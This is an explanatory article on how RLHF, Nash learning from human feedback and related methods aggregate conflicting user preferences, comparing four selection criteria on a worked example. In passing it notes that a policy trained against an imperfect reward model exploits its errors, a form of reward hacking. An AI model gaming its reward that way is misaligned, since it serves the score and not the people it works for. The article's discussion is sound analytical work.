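# Choosing Model Behavior by Worst-Case Guarantees, Expected Satisfaction or Minimax Regret

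## The choice to be made, the data and the four criteria

A single language model may serve millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contested social question, where some users want directness and others care more that the answer avoids harm and stereotypes. The model still has to answer in some way. Developers train it on people's judgments of its answers, and the training merges those judgments into one pattern of behavior, whether or not anyone chose the rule for merging them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model trained on the pooled judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

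A developer can also choose the rule openly. The rule could select the behavior that no alternative beats in pairwise comparison, the one with the highest average satisfaction, the one with the best outcome for the worst-off group, or the one with the smallest maximum regret. All four criteria sound reasonable, but they can lead to four different responses to the same prompt.

### Policies, comparisons and win rates

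A user sends a model some text, called a prompt, and the model returns text, called a response, which it draws at random. The model's behavior is therefore a policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over possible responses for each prompt. A lottery is a probability distribution over any fixed list of options, such as the possible responses to a single prompt or the models among which an operator routes requests. A lottery may put all its probability on one option.

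Evidence about what people want comes mostly from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. In response to a question about who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second response, a choice few people would dispute.

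Where people disagree, the basic summary is the win rate of one response over another, which is the share of users who prefer it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers it. The margin is the win rate minus the loss rate, so a response that 60% of users prefer has a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The win rate equals one half plus half the margin, and some papers report one while others report the other. Both measures extend to lotteries by drawing a response from each lottery and asking which one a random user prefers.

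A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, but there may not be one. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a majority can prefer x to y, another majority y to z, and a third z to x, even when every individual ranks the three consistently. Every response then loses to some other response, which is one reason to consider lotteries over responses.

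### Utilities, groups and a running example

A comparison shows which response a person prefers but not by how much. Utility measures how much a person values a response, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A user group is a set of users the analysis treats together, such as those who write in the same language.

Someone has to decide which groups to distinguish, and the decision matters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose preferences count. It also warns that an average can hide errors about groups. Suppose two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still reproduces the population figure of 0.5.

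The running example has one prompt, four possible responses and two groups of users. Group M makes up 60% of users and group N the other 40%. Everyone within a group has the same utilities.

| Response | Utility for M (60% of users) | Utility for N (40% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can think of A as the bluntest answer to a contested question and D as the most guarded. M ranks the responses A, B, C, D, and N ranks them in reverse order.

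The example assumes that everyone faces the same lottery. A model that can tell the groups apart could give A to group M and D to group N, and nobody would have to compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies models that do this using a user's settings or stored memory. The choice is still hard when the model lacks such information or when one behavior has to hold for everyone.

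People also choose inconsistently. In the Bradley-Terry model, a user picks x over y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is that user's utility and β is the reliability of the choices. At β = 5, a member of M picks A over D 92% of the time but A over B only 62% of the time, because A and B are almost equally good for that person. At β = 50, the figure for A over B rises to 99%. When β is high, choices almost always follow utility, but as Brodkey and colleagues point out, they no longer show how strong a preference is. A user who barely prefers A picks it almost as often as a user who badly wants it.

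*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user an individual Bradley-Terry model, whereas the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to everybody's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to work in 2011 on learning from preferences. Developers start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions and collect comparisons of its responses. They then fit the reward model, a function that scores any response to any prompt, so that the Bradley-Terry formula with scores in place of utilities predicts the comparisons as well as possible. Finally, they train the policy to produce responses with high scores. The scores describe what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" person, a single user whose utility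 best explains everybody's choices at once.

During that last step, developers normally subtract a KL penalty for moving the trained policy away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before the step. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over responses y of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference. Suppose the reference gives each of the four responses a probability of one quarter. The penalty is then λ · log 4, about 1.39λ, for a policy that always gives the same response, and about 0.69λ for one that splits evenly between two responses. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because a reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to drift will exploit its errors. The running example sets λ to zero.

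### The four criteria

U(π, g) is the average utility that group g gets from policy π, w(g) is the share of users in that group, and P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π over another policy π′.

- The worst-case-opponent criterion selects the policy whose lowest win rate against any alternative policy is as high as possible: maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).
- Expected satisfaction is the average utility that users get, each user weighted equally, and the criterion selects the policy with the most of it: maximize over π the sum over g of w(g) · U(π, g).
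- The worst-off-group criterion selects the policy that gives the least satisfied group the highest utility: maximize over π the minimum over g of U(π, g).
- Regret is how much less utility a group gets from a policy than from the best policy available for that group, and minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest: minimize over π the maximum over g of [max over π′ of U(π′, g) − U(π, g)].

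The worst-case-opponent criterion can also be described as a preference game. Two players each pick a response, and a player's payoff is the share of users who prefer that player's response. The criterion selects an equilibrium strategy of this game. Voting theorists call this strategy a maximal lottery, and others call it a von Neumann winner or minimax winner. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), trains a policy toward that equilibrium. If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that response.

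If users always choose the response they value more, the worst-case-opponent criterion picks A, expected satisfaction picks B, minimax regret over single responses picks C, and the worst-off-group criterion picks D.

The "if" matters only for A, since the other three criteria depend on utilities, not choices. With noisier users, A may no longer be selected. At β = 5, the population prefers B to A by about 52% to 48%, because group N's preference for B is stronger, and so more reliable, than group M's preference for A.

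The criteria also differ in what one must know to apply them. The worst-case-opponent criterion needs only win rates, while the others need utilities. Comparisons reveal at most the differences between a person's utilities, a limit that Liu and colleagues stress for fitted rewards. Adding 1 to all four of N's utilities changes no comparison. It raises every average by 0.4 and leaves every regret the same, so expected satisfaction still picks B and minimax regret still picks C. The worst-off-group criterion, however, switches from D to A, because M is now the worse-off group. Anyone who applies that criterion needs a reason from outside the comparisons for aligning the two groups' scales as the table does.

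### What the worst case ranges over

Much of the literature promises good behavior "in the worst case", but the guarantees are quite different. Each proposal chooses the policy that maximizes the minimum of some value over a set Z. The choice of Z matters most, followed by the choice of value. The picks in the table again assume that users always choose the response they value more.

| Z ranges over | Value whose minimum counts | Pick in the running example |
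|---|---|---|
| Rival policies | Win rate among all users | A |
| User groups | Utility of the group | D |
| Mixes of groups, from all M to all N, together with rival policies | Win rate in a population with that mix | A coin toss between A and D |
| Estimates of the reward | Reward according to the estimate | Depends on the estimates |

The worst-case-opponent criterion assumes that the policy will meet the strongest opponent, but it counts users only through an average. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the goal of NLHF as a policy that "wins on average against any opponent". Response A has the best possible guarantee against opponents, since nothing beats it, yet it leaves 40% of users with a utility of zero. It is therefore the cautious choice if "worst case" refers to opponents, but the most reckless of the four if it refers to groups of users. Cai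 and colleagues note that IPO, a method that trains directly on pairwise preferences, gives no protection against stronger opponents because it compares the policy with one fixed opponent.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose a minimum over groups. They fit a separate reward model for each group and train one policy to raise the reward of whichever group currently does worst. They also define an "alignment gap", which is how much worse a group does under the shared policy than under the policy made for it. Apart from the KL penalty they include, this gap is the group's regret. Minimax regret uses the same set Z as the worst-off-group criterion, because minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the minimum of minus the regret over groups. The two criteria differ only in the value they use, which changes the pick from D to C.

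The mix of groups is a third possibility. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers, into four groups by the language of the prompt. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that does best overall but noticeably worse in some languages. The paper's "robust lottery" takes the minimum over rivals and plausible mixes of groups at once. It spreads its probability over four models, and its lowest win rate in any language group is considerably higher than the maximal lottery's.

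If the population in the running example might be all M users or all N users, the same rule favors a coin toss between A and D, which may look odd. The coin toss has the best guarantee, a win rate of 25%, counting a tie as half a win. In a population of M users, the rival A wins whenever the coin lands on D and ties otherwise. In a population of N users, the rival D wins whenever it lands on A and ties otherwise. Any single response can meet a population and a rival that beat it every time. The compromises B and C do badly because a narrow loss lowers the win rate as much as a heavy one.

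The result changes again when the value is average utility. If every mix is possible, the worst one consists entirely of the group that does worst, so the rule reduces to the worst-off-group criterion and picks D. Decision theorists call this rule maxmin expected utility, because it maximizes the minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions thought possible.

Finally, Z can be a set of guesses about the same thing. Reward models make errors, and a policy trained against a single one will exploit them. To guard against this, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes training against the lowest reward within a confidence region, which contains all reward functions that fit the comparisons about as well as the best one. A version that needs less computation trains several reward models and combines their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty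 in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight of ten reward models give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low score. The mean is high enough to accept the response, the minimum is low enough to reject it, and intermediate rules subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. These methods address errors in the reward models, not fairness between users. The ten models may all estimate the reward of a single user, or of an average over everybody, so a policy that is safe against their errors can still give group N nothing.

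Distortion, the usual measure of how much average utility a method can lose, involves another worst case, taken over the populations of users the method might be used on.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Groups M and N disagree, but their disagreement involves no uncertainty because the table gives their utilities and shares exactly. More data would not reduce the disagreement. Uncertainty means not knowing what users want or who the users will be. A developer might be unsure whether N values D at 0.5 or 0.3, or might expect M to shrink after the product launches in another country. If M fell to 40% of users, expected satisfaction would pick C instead of B, even though no one's preferences had changed. When even the probabilities of such possibilities are unknown, the developer faces ambiguity.

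Lasting disagreement between users and randomness in each user's answers can produce the same data. Suppose 60% of the answers to "A or D?" favor A. In the running example, this is because 60% of users always prefer A and 40% always prefer D. The result would be the same if all users were alike, each leaning slightly toward A and choosing it six times in ten, or if a fifth of users firmly preferred A and the rest had no preference but had to answer, so they tossed a coin. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices, one per person, is enough to distinguish such cases. Yet the cases call for different decisions. All four criteria rank A above D if users are alike and lean toward A, but the criteria give conflicting answers if users are permanently split.

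Asking the same person twice helps distinguish the three cases. In all three, two different users contradict each other 48% of the time. A single user who answers the question twice gives a different second answer 48% of the time if all users are alike, never if the population is permanently split, and 40% of the time if most people answer at random. The gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. But a figure like 40% could also come from users who differ mildly and choose noisily, so Saravanan and colleagues also let people decline to choose. In their simulations, 512 anonymous answers per question were enough to tell the cases apart only when combined with a much smaller number of both repeated answers and answers where people could decline.

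Common practice tends to skip this step. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one underlying truth. *RewardUQ* (2026) divides uncertainty in the usual way into epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness in the data. It also adopts the common assumption that the randomness is entirely in people's answers, not in the reward. On that assumption, a lasting 60/40 split is indistinguishable from one typical user's wavering. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead counts disagreement among annotators as a kind of uncertainty that should lower an option's score. In the running example, such a discount would lower A's score the most and leave D's unchanged, so increasing it would eventually move the choice from B to C and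 then to D. That result may be defensible, but it favors the worse-off group, and a developer who adopts the discount as a precaution against error favors that group without noticing.

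## Finding a policy that no alternative beats

The worst-case-opponent criterion uses only win rates, so computing it starts with a matrix of them. In the matrix below for the running example, each entry is the share of users who prefer the row's response to the column's. Group M has 60% of the users, so its preference decides every comparison. A response scores one half against itself.

| | A | B | C | D |
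|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **D** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

### Solving the preference game

Let p(i) be the probability that a lottery gives to response i. Against a single rival response j, the lottery's win rate is the sum over i of p(i) · P(i ≻ j). The opponent may use a lottery too, but the result is then an average of the results against single responses, and an average is never lower than its lowest member. So it is enough to check the columns one at a time, and the best lottery solves a linear program. Maximize v subject to these constraints:

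- the sum over i of p(i) · P(i ≻ j) is at least v, for every response j;
- the probabilities p(i) are not negative and add up to 1.

Row A has no entry below 0.5. Any lottery that gives some probability to B, C or D scores below 0.5 in column A. The program's solution therefore puts all the probability on A, with v = 0.5.

The value of every preference game is one half. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent may copy it. P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ i) add to 1, so a policy that plays against its own copy wins exactly half the time. Some policy does guarantee one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same whichever player commits first. If the opponent commits first, we can get one half by copying the opponent, so we can also guarantee one half when we commit first. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) states the same result in margins,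 where the value is always zero.

A win rate of 70% or 80% is therefore always measured against a particular opponent. To test a policy against a fixed list of rivals, one computes its win rate against each and takes the lowest. For a policy that always answers D, the lowest is 40%, ten points below the best possible guarantee of 50%.

### A cycle of three responses

The lottery has more work to do when every response loses to some other. Suppose that response 1 beats 2 by a margin of a, 2 beats 3 by b, and 3 beats 1 by c. We look for probabilities that make the lottery's margin zero against each response:

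- against 1: c · p(3) − a · p(2) = 0
- against 2: a · p(1) − b · p(3) = 0
- against 3: b · p(2) − c · p(1) = 0

The solution is p(1) : p(2) : p(3) = b : c : a, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Response 3 has the lowest probability even though it wins its comparison with 1 by the largest margin. Now suppose that some users who ranked 1 just above 3 swap the two, so that c rises to 0.4. The probability of response 3 *falls* from 1/6 to 1/7, although the only change was in its favor. An opponent now has more to gain from playing 3, so the probability of response 2, which beats 3, rises. Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity, and it also occurs in trained models, as discussed below.

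### Origins and consistency properties

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), and the name "von Neumann winner" to Dudík and colleagues (2015). *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that using margins instead of win rates in the matrix does not change the solution.

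Much of the case for maximal lotteries rests on consistency properties. They always select a Condorcet winner if there is one (Condorcet consistency). They are also population consistent, meaning that if the same lottery is maximal in two separate populations, it is maximal in the merged population. This holds because a lottery that loses to no rival in either population loses to none in the two combined. Swamy and colleagues consider this important for developers who reuse preference datasets. Population consistency doesn't help when the populations disagree, as M and N do.

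A third property of maximal lotteries concerns clones, which are variants of one option that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding clones of one response leaves the probabilities of the other responses unchanged. This matters for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model lacks this property. Two labelers rank three responses x, y, z, and three labelers rank them z, x, y. Response z beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery selects z. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons gives x the highest score, because x wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and z wins only 6. But every labeler ranks y directly below x, so y is a clone of x, and without y in the data the reward model would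 score z highest.

Clone invariance leaves open how the probability divides among the clones, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) points out. Composition consistency is stronger because it also fixes that division. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Letting a randomly drawn user decide, which in the running example means A with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, satisfies population consistency and clone invariance but not composition consistency or Condorcet consistency.

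### Training a language model toward the equilibrium

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write down the matrix. Munos and colleagues replace it with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the win rate of one over the other. They suggest starting with a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. A preference model's predictions depend much less than a reward model's scores on which responses people happened to compare, because each reward score summarizes how a response fared against the others in the data.

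The trained version of the game includes the KL penalty for both players. The first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − λ · KL(π, π₀) + λ · KL(π′, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. To find its form, hold the opponent fixed. The best reply multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(win rate against the opponent / λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

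π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / λ).

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm has to search for a π that yields itself when plugged in. Repeatedly replacing the policy with its best reply does not work. In the three-response cycle, the best reply to 1 is 3, to 3 is 2, and to 2 is 1, so without a penalty the policy cycles forever. The algorithms in use take smaller steps instead.

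Swamy and colleagues showed that one model can play both sides, because the game is symmetric and two players that start from the same policy and follow the same update rule stay identical at every step. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several outputs from the current policy, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and rewards each output by the share of the others it beats. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not on language models. When they combined the preferences of several subpopulations so that they formed a cycle, SPO found the equilibrium mixture, while training on a reward model always ended in a deterministic policy.

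The guarantee for SPO covers the average of all policies produced during training, not the last one. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) explains that this is a problem for large models because deploying the average would mean storing and running every past version. Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, was an early answer. Its current policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to the product of its probabilities under the two policies, each raised to a power. The pull toward the reference damps the circling, and the last policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game.

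Later solvers mostly improve speed and the fit between the theory and what a neural network can do. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then makes the real step from the original position. The distance to the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor with each update, though the factor gets closer to 1 as λ gets smaller. All of these methods need win rates, which are expensive to collect. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses that the training algorithm can learn the payoffs only by comparing responses it selects, and finds that it needs to explore deliberately.

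### Results of the trained versions

In the first experiments, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize texts and had a large language model judge the summaries. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports the main result, a win rate of 0.598 for a Nash-MD policy against the same model trained with RLHF.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, ran a larger comparison. They started from a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, and gave it three rounds of self-play, each with new prompts. A reward model and a preference model, which reads both responses together, supplied the preferences in place of people. They compared the results with those of SPPO, another self-play method, and an iterated form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.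 The two benchmarks measure the percentage of wins against a fixed baseline model.

| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| Iterative Nash policy optimization | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
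| Iterative Nash policy optimization | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

In the rows with the reward model, preferences come from a single score, so they cannot form a cycle. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the response with the top score is then both the optimum of RLHF and the equilibrium of the game. The Nash method still leads DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval in these rows, and most of that lead probably comes from a better training procedure rather than a different criterion. Switching to the preference model adds another 5 points.

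Zhou and colleagues compared six solvers on Gemma 2 2B, another small open model, using prompts from a safety dataset. A second copy of Gemma, trained on public preference data, served as the true preference. Their own method reached a win rate of 77.4% against the reference policy, ahead of Nash-MD at 72.9%, and won every direct comparison, sometimes by less than a point. They describe the preferences as non-transitive because a solver called MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat Nash-MD head to head. But both solvers beat the reference, so this is not a cycle, and the table of win rates puts all six solvers in one consistent order. The results show that a single score cannot reproduce the win rates exactly, which is a weaker finding than non-transitivity.

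Neither experiment measures the guarantee. Testing against a handful of opponents gives only an upper limit on a policy's lowest win rate, because nobody may have trained the strongest opponent. Theorists measure the guarantee with the duality gap. Without the penalty, the gap equals 1 minus twice the lowest win rate, so it is 0 for A and 0.2 for D. For a language model, a reliable estimate would require freezing the policy and training a rival specifically to beat it.

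### What the reference policy changes

The guarantee of one half holds only for the game without a penalty. With the penalty, the result also depends on how often the reference policy produces each response. If A and D are the only responses, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than D's against any mixture of the two, so the ratio of A to D in the trained policy is the ratio in the reference times exp(0.1/λ). This factor is about 268,000 at λ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for their reported results. If the reference produces A and D about equally often, the trained policy almost always answers A. But if the reference produces A once for every million times it produces D, the trained policy answers A only 21% of the time, and a rival that always answers A beats it 58% of the time.

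Reference policies this lopsided are common when the responses are whole texts. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) took rankings from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of four responses, each set ranked by about 17 people. They then computed how likely several base models were to produce each response. In one case, a Qwen model gave one response 96% of the probability and another less than one part in a billion. They treat NLHF as a voting rule with two inputs, the rankings and the reference policy, and ask which properties still hold.

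As λ goes to zero, the policy approaches a maximal lottery. At any fixed λ, monotonicity holds for all possible rankings only if λ is at least 1/8, or 3/8 if people may omit some comparisons or give inconsistent ones. Munos and colleagues' λ is far below both. In one CoVal case, at λ = 0.01, one person moved a response up in their ranking and its probability dropped from 0.59 to 0.45. Among the sets of rankings where one person's vote made a noticeable difference, about 5% contained such a failure at λ = 0.01 and none did at 0.1. However, raising λ also weakens the effect of a majority. When A and D are equally likely in the reference, a λ of 3/8 raises A's probability only from 50% to 57%, despite its 60% majority.

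No choice of λ prevents a related failure, in which a new participant lowers a response's probability by ranking it first. This happened in as many as 18% of the vote-sensitive cases. It happened slightly more often with DPO, even though DPO is monotone at every penalty strength.

The most important problem in practice may be that the order of training matters. Developers often train in stages, using the model from one stage as the reference for the next. If they train with NLHF on one half of the participants and then on the other, they may get a different policy than if they reversed the order. Holliday and colleagues found this order dependence in 18 to 21% of the CoVal cases at λ = 0.01, and in at least half of those, the two orders placed 35% or more of the probability differently. With DPO, the order makes no difference in theory. Holliday and colleagues also trained real models with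 Nash-MD. Most ended up close to the theoretical policy, but in some cases the reference gave almost no probability to the response people strongly supported, and training settled on another response that had been more likely at the start. Changing the training settings did not fix this.

Holliday and colleagues do not want developers to reject NLHF because of these findings. But they doubt that the axioms that single out maximal lotteries are more compelling than monotonicity, which maximal lotteries violate.

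### Users whom the guarantee leaves out

Even with no penalty and perfect data, the criterion averages over users before it takes the worst case. A wins 60% of the time against every rival, yet every member of N prefers each rival to A. Because the game uses only the overall win rate, the choice would still be A if N made up 49% of the users.

The criterion also doesn't account for how much people care. Replacing B with A raises M's utility by 0.1 and lowers N's by 0.2, which reduces the average from 0.62 to 0.60, but A still wins because M is the 60% majority. Noisy choices reduce this problem slightly. At β = 5, B narrowly beats A and also beats C with 54% and D with 60%, so the maximal lottery switches to B, which also has the highest expected satisfaction.

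Training also averages over prompts. A policy that could treat each prompt separately would reach equilibrium on all of them, but a real network has limited capacity and can offset losses on rare prompts with wins on common ones.

### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Liu, Long and colleagues showed that, if there are no exact ties, the equilibrium puts all its probability on one response if and only if that response beats every other. The equilibrium can therefore spread its probability, and perhaps leave room for minorities, only when no response beats all the others. A policy that always gives the same response loses to any response that beats it, so it can be an equilibrium only if no response beats it. And if some response beats all the others, every policy that sometimes gives a different one loses to it. This holds even when the other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples,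 three responses beat each other in a circle while a fourth beats all three with 51 to 53%, and the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

How often a winner exists depends on how people's rankings arise. Liu, Long and colleagues assume that m people rank n responses independently, each by repeatedly picking the next response with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The weights are the same for everybody and stay within fixed bounds. The probability of a Condorcet winner then shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three people, this is 1/√n, so if we also ignore constants, they would have a winner about once in a hundred times when ranking 10,000 responses. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that NLHF will usually preserve a variety of responses where RLHF collapses to one.

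The result depends heavily on the assumption that people differ only by chance, whereas real disagreement often comes in blocs. It still holds when a minority has arbitrary preferences, but not when a majority shares a ranking. In the running example, the response M ranks first wins no matter how many others are added. Short lists also tend to have winners. When Liu, Long and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, only about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. On the pooled LMArena votes, the maximal lottery put all its probability on a single model.

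When there is a cycle, the mixture has the advantage of changing gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe three equally common types of people whose preferences form a perfect cycle, so the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If one type becomes slightly rarer, these probabilities shift slightly. The RLHF solution gives all its probability to one response and jumps to another when a different type becomes slightly more common than the rest. But the equilibrium can also jump when one response beats all the others. If M's share fell from 51% to 49%, the choice would switch from A to D. Robust lotteries try to reduce this sensitivity.

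### Offering several responses

The 50% ceiling applies to a model that gives one response. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) lets the model offer k responses, from which each user picks a favorite. The model wins if a random user likes one of its k responses at least as much as a rival's single response. The highest win rate that can be guaranteed in general is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two responses and three quarters for three.

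A model can reach it by drawing k times from one well-chosen policy, and the proof again relies on copying. In a game with k + 1 players, each player submits one response and wins if a random user strictly prefers it to all the others. If everyone draws from the same policy, symmetry limits each player's chance of winning to 1/(k + 1). The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy, so no player can improve their chance by switching to another. A rival facing k draws from that policy is in the same position as a player who switches, so it wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

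The ordinary NLHF policy is the wrong one to draw several responses from. When a majority winner exists, the policy always returns it, so all k draws are the same. In the running example, the user sees only A. All of M is content, all of N would prefer B, and the win rate against B stays at 60% however large k becomes. With a narrower majority, it would stay just above one half. A policy that gives A with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4 guarantees a win rate of 76% with two draws, because the draws often include a response that suits each group. Always showing A and D together would satisfy everybody.

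Diversity lowers the worst-case win rate if the user sees only one response. The 60/40 policy's lowest win rate is then 46%, counting ties as half a win, compared with 50% for A. That loss is small, but Cai and Zheng's general guarantee for a policy designed for two draws and used for one is a win rate of only a third. Training is also harder. Self-play provably converges for k = 1, but there is no general proof that it finds the equilibrium for larger k.

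## Maximizing average satisfaction from comparisons

A developer who had the table of utilities could maximize expected satisfaction by choosing the response with the highest average. In the running example, the averages are 0.60 for A, 0.62 for B, 0.59 for C and 0.50 for D, so the developer would choose B. Mixing responses can't raise the average above 0.62, because a lottery's average utility is a weighted average of those four numbers. In practice, the developer has only comparisons, which show which response each person prefers but not how strongly.

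### How noisy choices reveal intensity

If users always choose the response they value more, the comparisons can't show that B has a higher average than A. If N valued B at 0.01 instead of 0.2, none of the choices would change, but A would have the higher average.

If users always choose the response they value more, the loss has no limit. Suppose 51% of users value response x at 0.01 and y at 0, while the other 49% value y at 1 and x at 0. Response x wins the majority vote, but its average utility is about 0.005, compared with 0.49 for y.

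Errors in people's choices help here because people make more of them when their preference is weak. In the Bradley-Terry model at β = 5, the 49% who strongly prefer y choose it 99% of the time, but the 51% who barely prefer x choose it only slightly more often than y. As a result, y wins 74% of the comparisons.

The same thing happens in the running example. These are the win rates at β = 5, in percent:

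| | A | B | C | D | Average against the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 | 48.1 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| **B** | 51.9 | 50 | 53.6 | 60.1 | 55.2 |
| **C** | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
| **D** | 41.5 | 39.9 | 40.5 | 50 | 40.6 |

The preference game therefore selects B, the response with the highest average utility. Between A and B, each member of M has a margin of 0.24 for A, and each member of N has a margin of 0.46 for B. Weighted by group size, these margins come to about 0.15 for A and 0.18 for B. If choices were perfectly reliable, both margins would be 1, and only group size would matter.

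For small differences in utility, a person's margin is close to β/2 times the difference. If this held exactly for all differences, the population's margin between two responses would be proportional to the difference between their average utilities, and winning comparisons would be the same as maximizing average utility. But the logistic curve flattens for larger differences, so strong preferences count for less than they would in average utility.

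In the running example, B stays ahead of A for every β up to about 13. Above that, people choose so consistently that a difference of 0.1 counts almost as much as one of 0.2. A low β makes the comparisons more informative about intensity but also requires more of them. At β = 1, B beats A only 50.5% of the time, and the developer would need about 41,000 comparisons of those two responses for B's lead to reach twice its standard error. At β = 5, about 2,800 are enough.

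All of this assumes that everyone has the same β. A person's choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so a careful person with a mild preference looks the same as a careless person with a strong one. The group that answers more consistently therefore gets more influence, whether or not it cares more. For example, if M answered at β = 10 and N at β = 5, A would beat B again, with 54.6%.

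*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) drops DPO's assumption of a single β and fits a distribution of β along with the policy. On the PRISM data, it fitted the choices of demographic subgroups better than ordinary DPO did, with about the same fit overall. But a fitted distribution of β shows only that consistency varies, not whether the consistent answers came from people who care more or from people who read more carefully.

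### What a pooled reward model ranks

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the pooled reward model in RLHF ranks responses by their average win rates in the data, which voting theorists call Borda scores. At the best fit, changing any single reward score slightly makes no difference to the fitting error. This requires each response's predicted average win rate against the sampled rivals to equal its average win rate in the data. A response with a higher reward score always has a higher predicted average, so it must also have a higher observed average.

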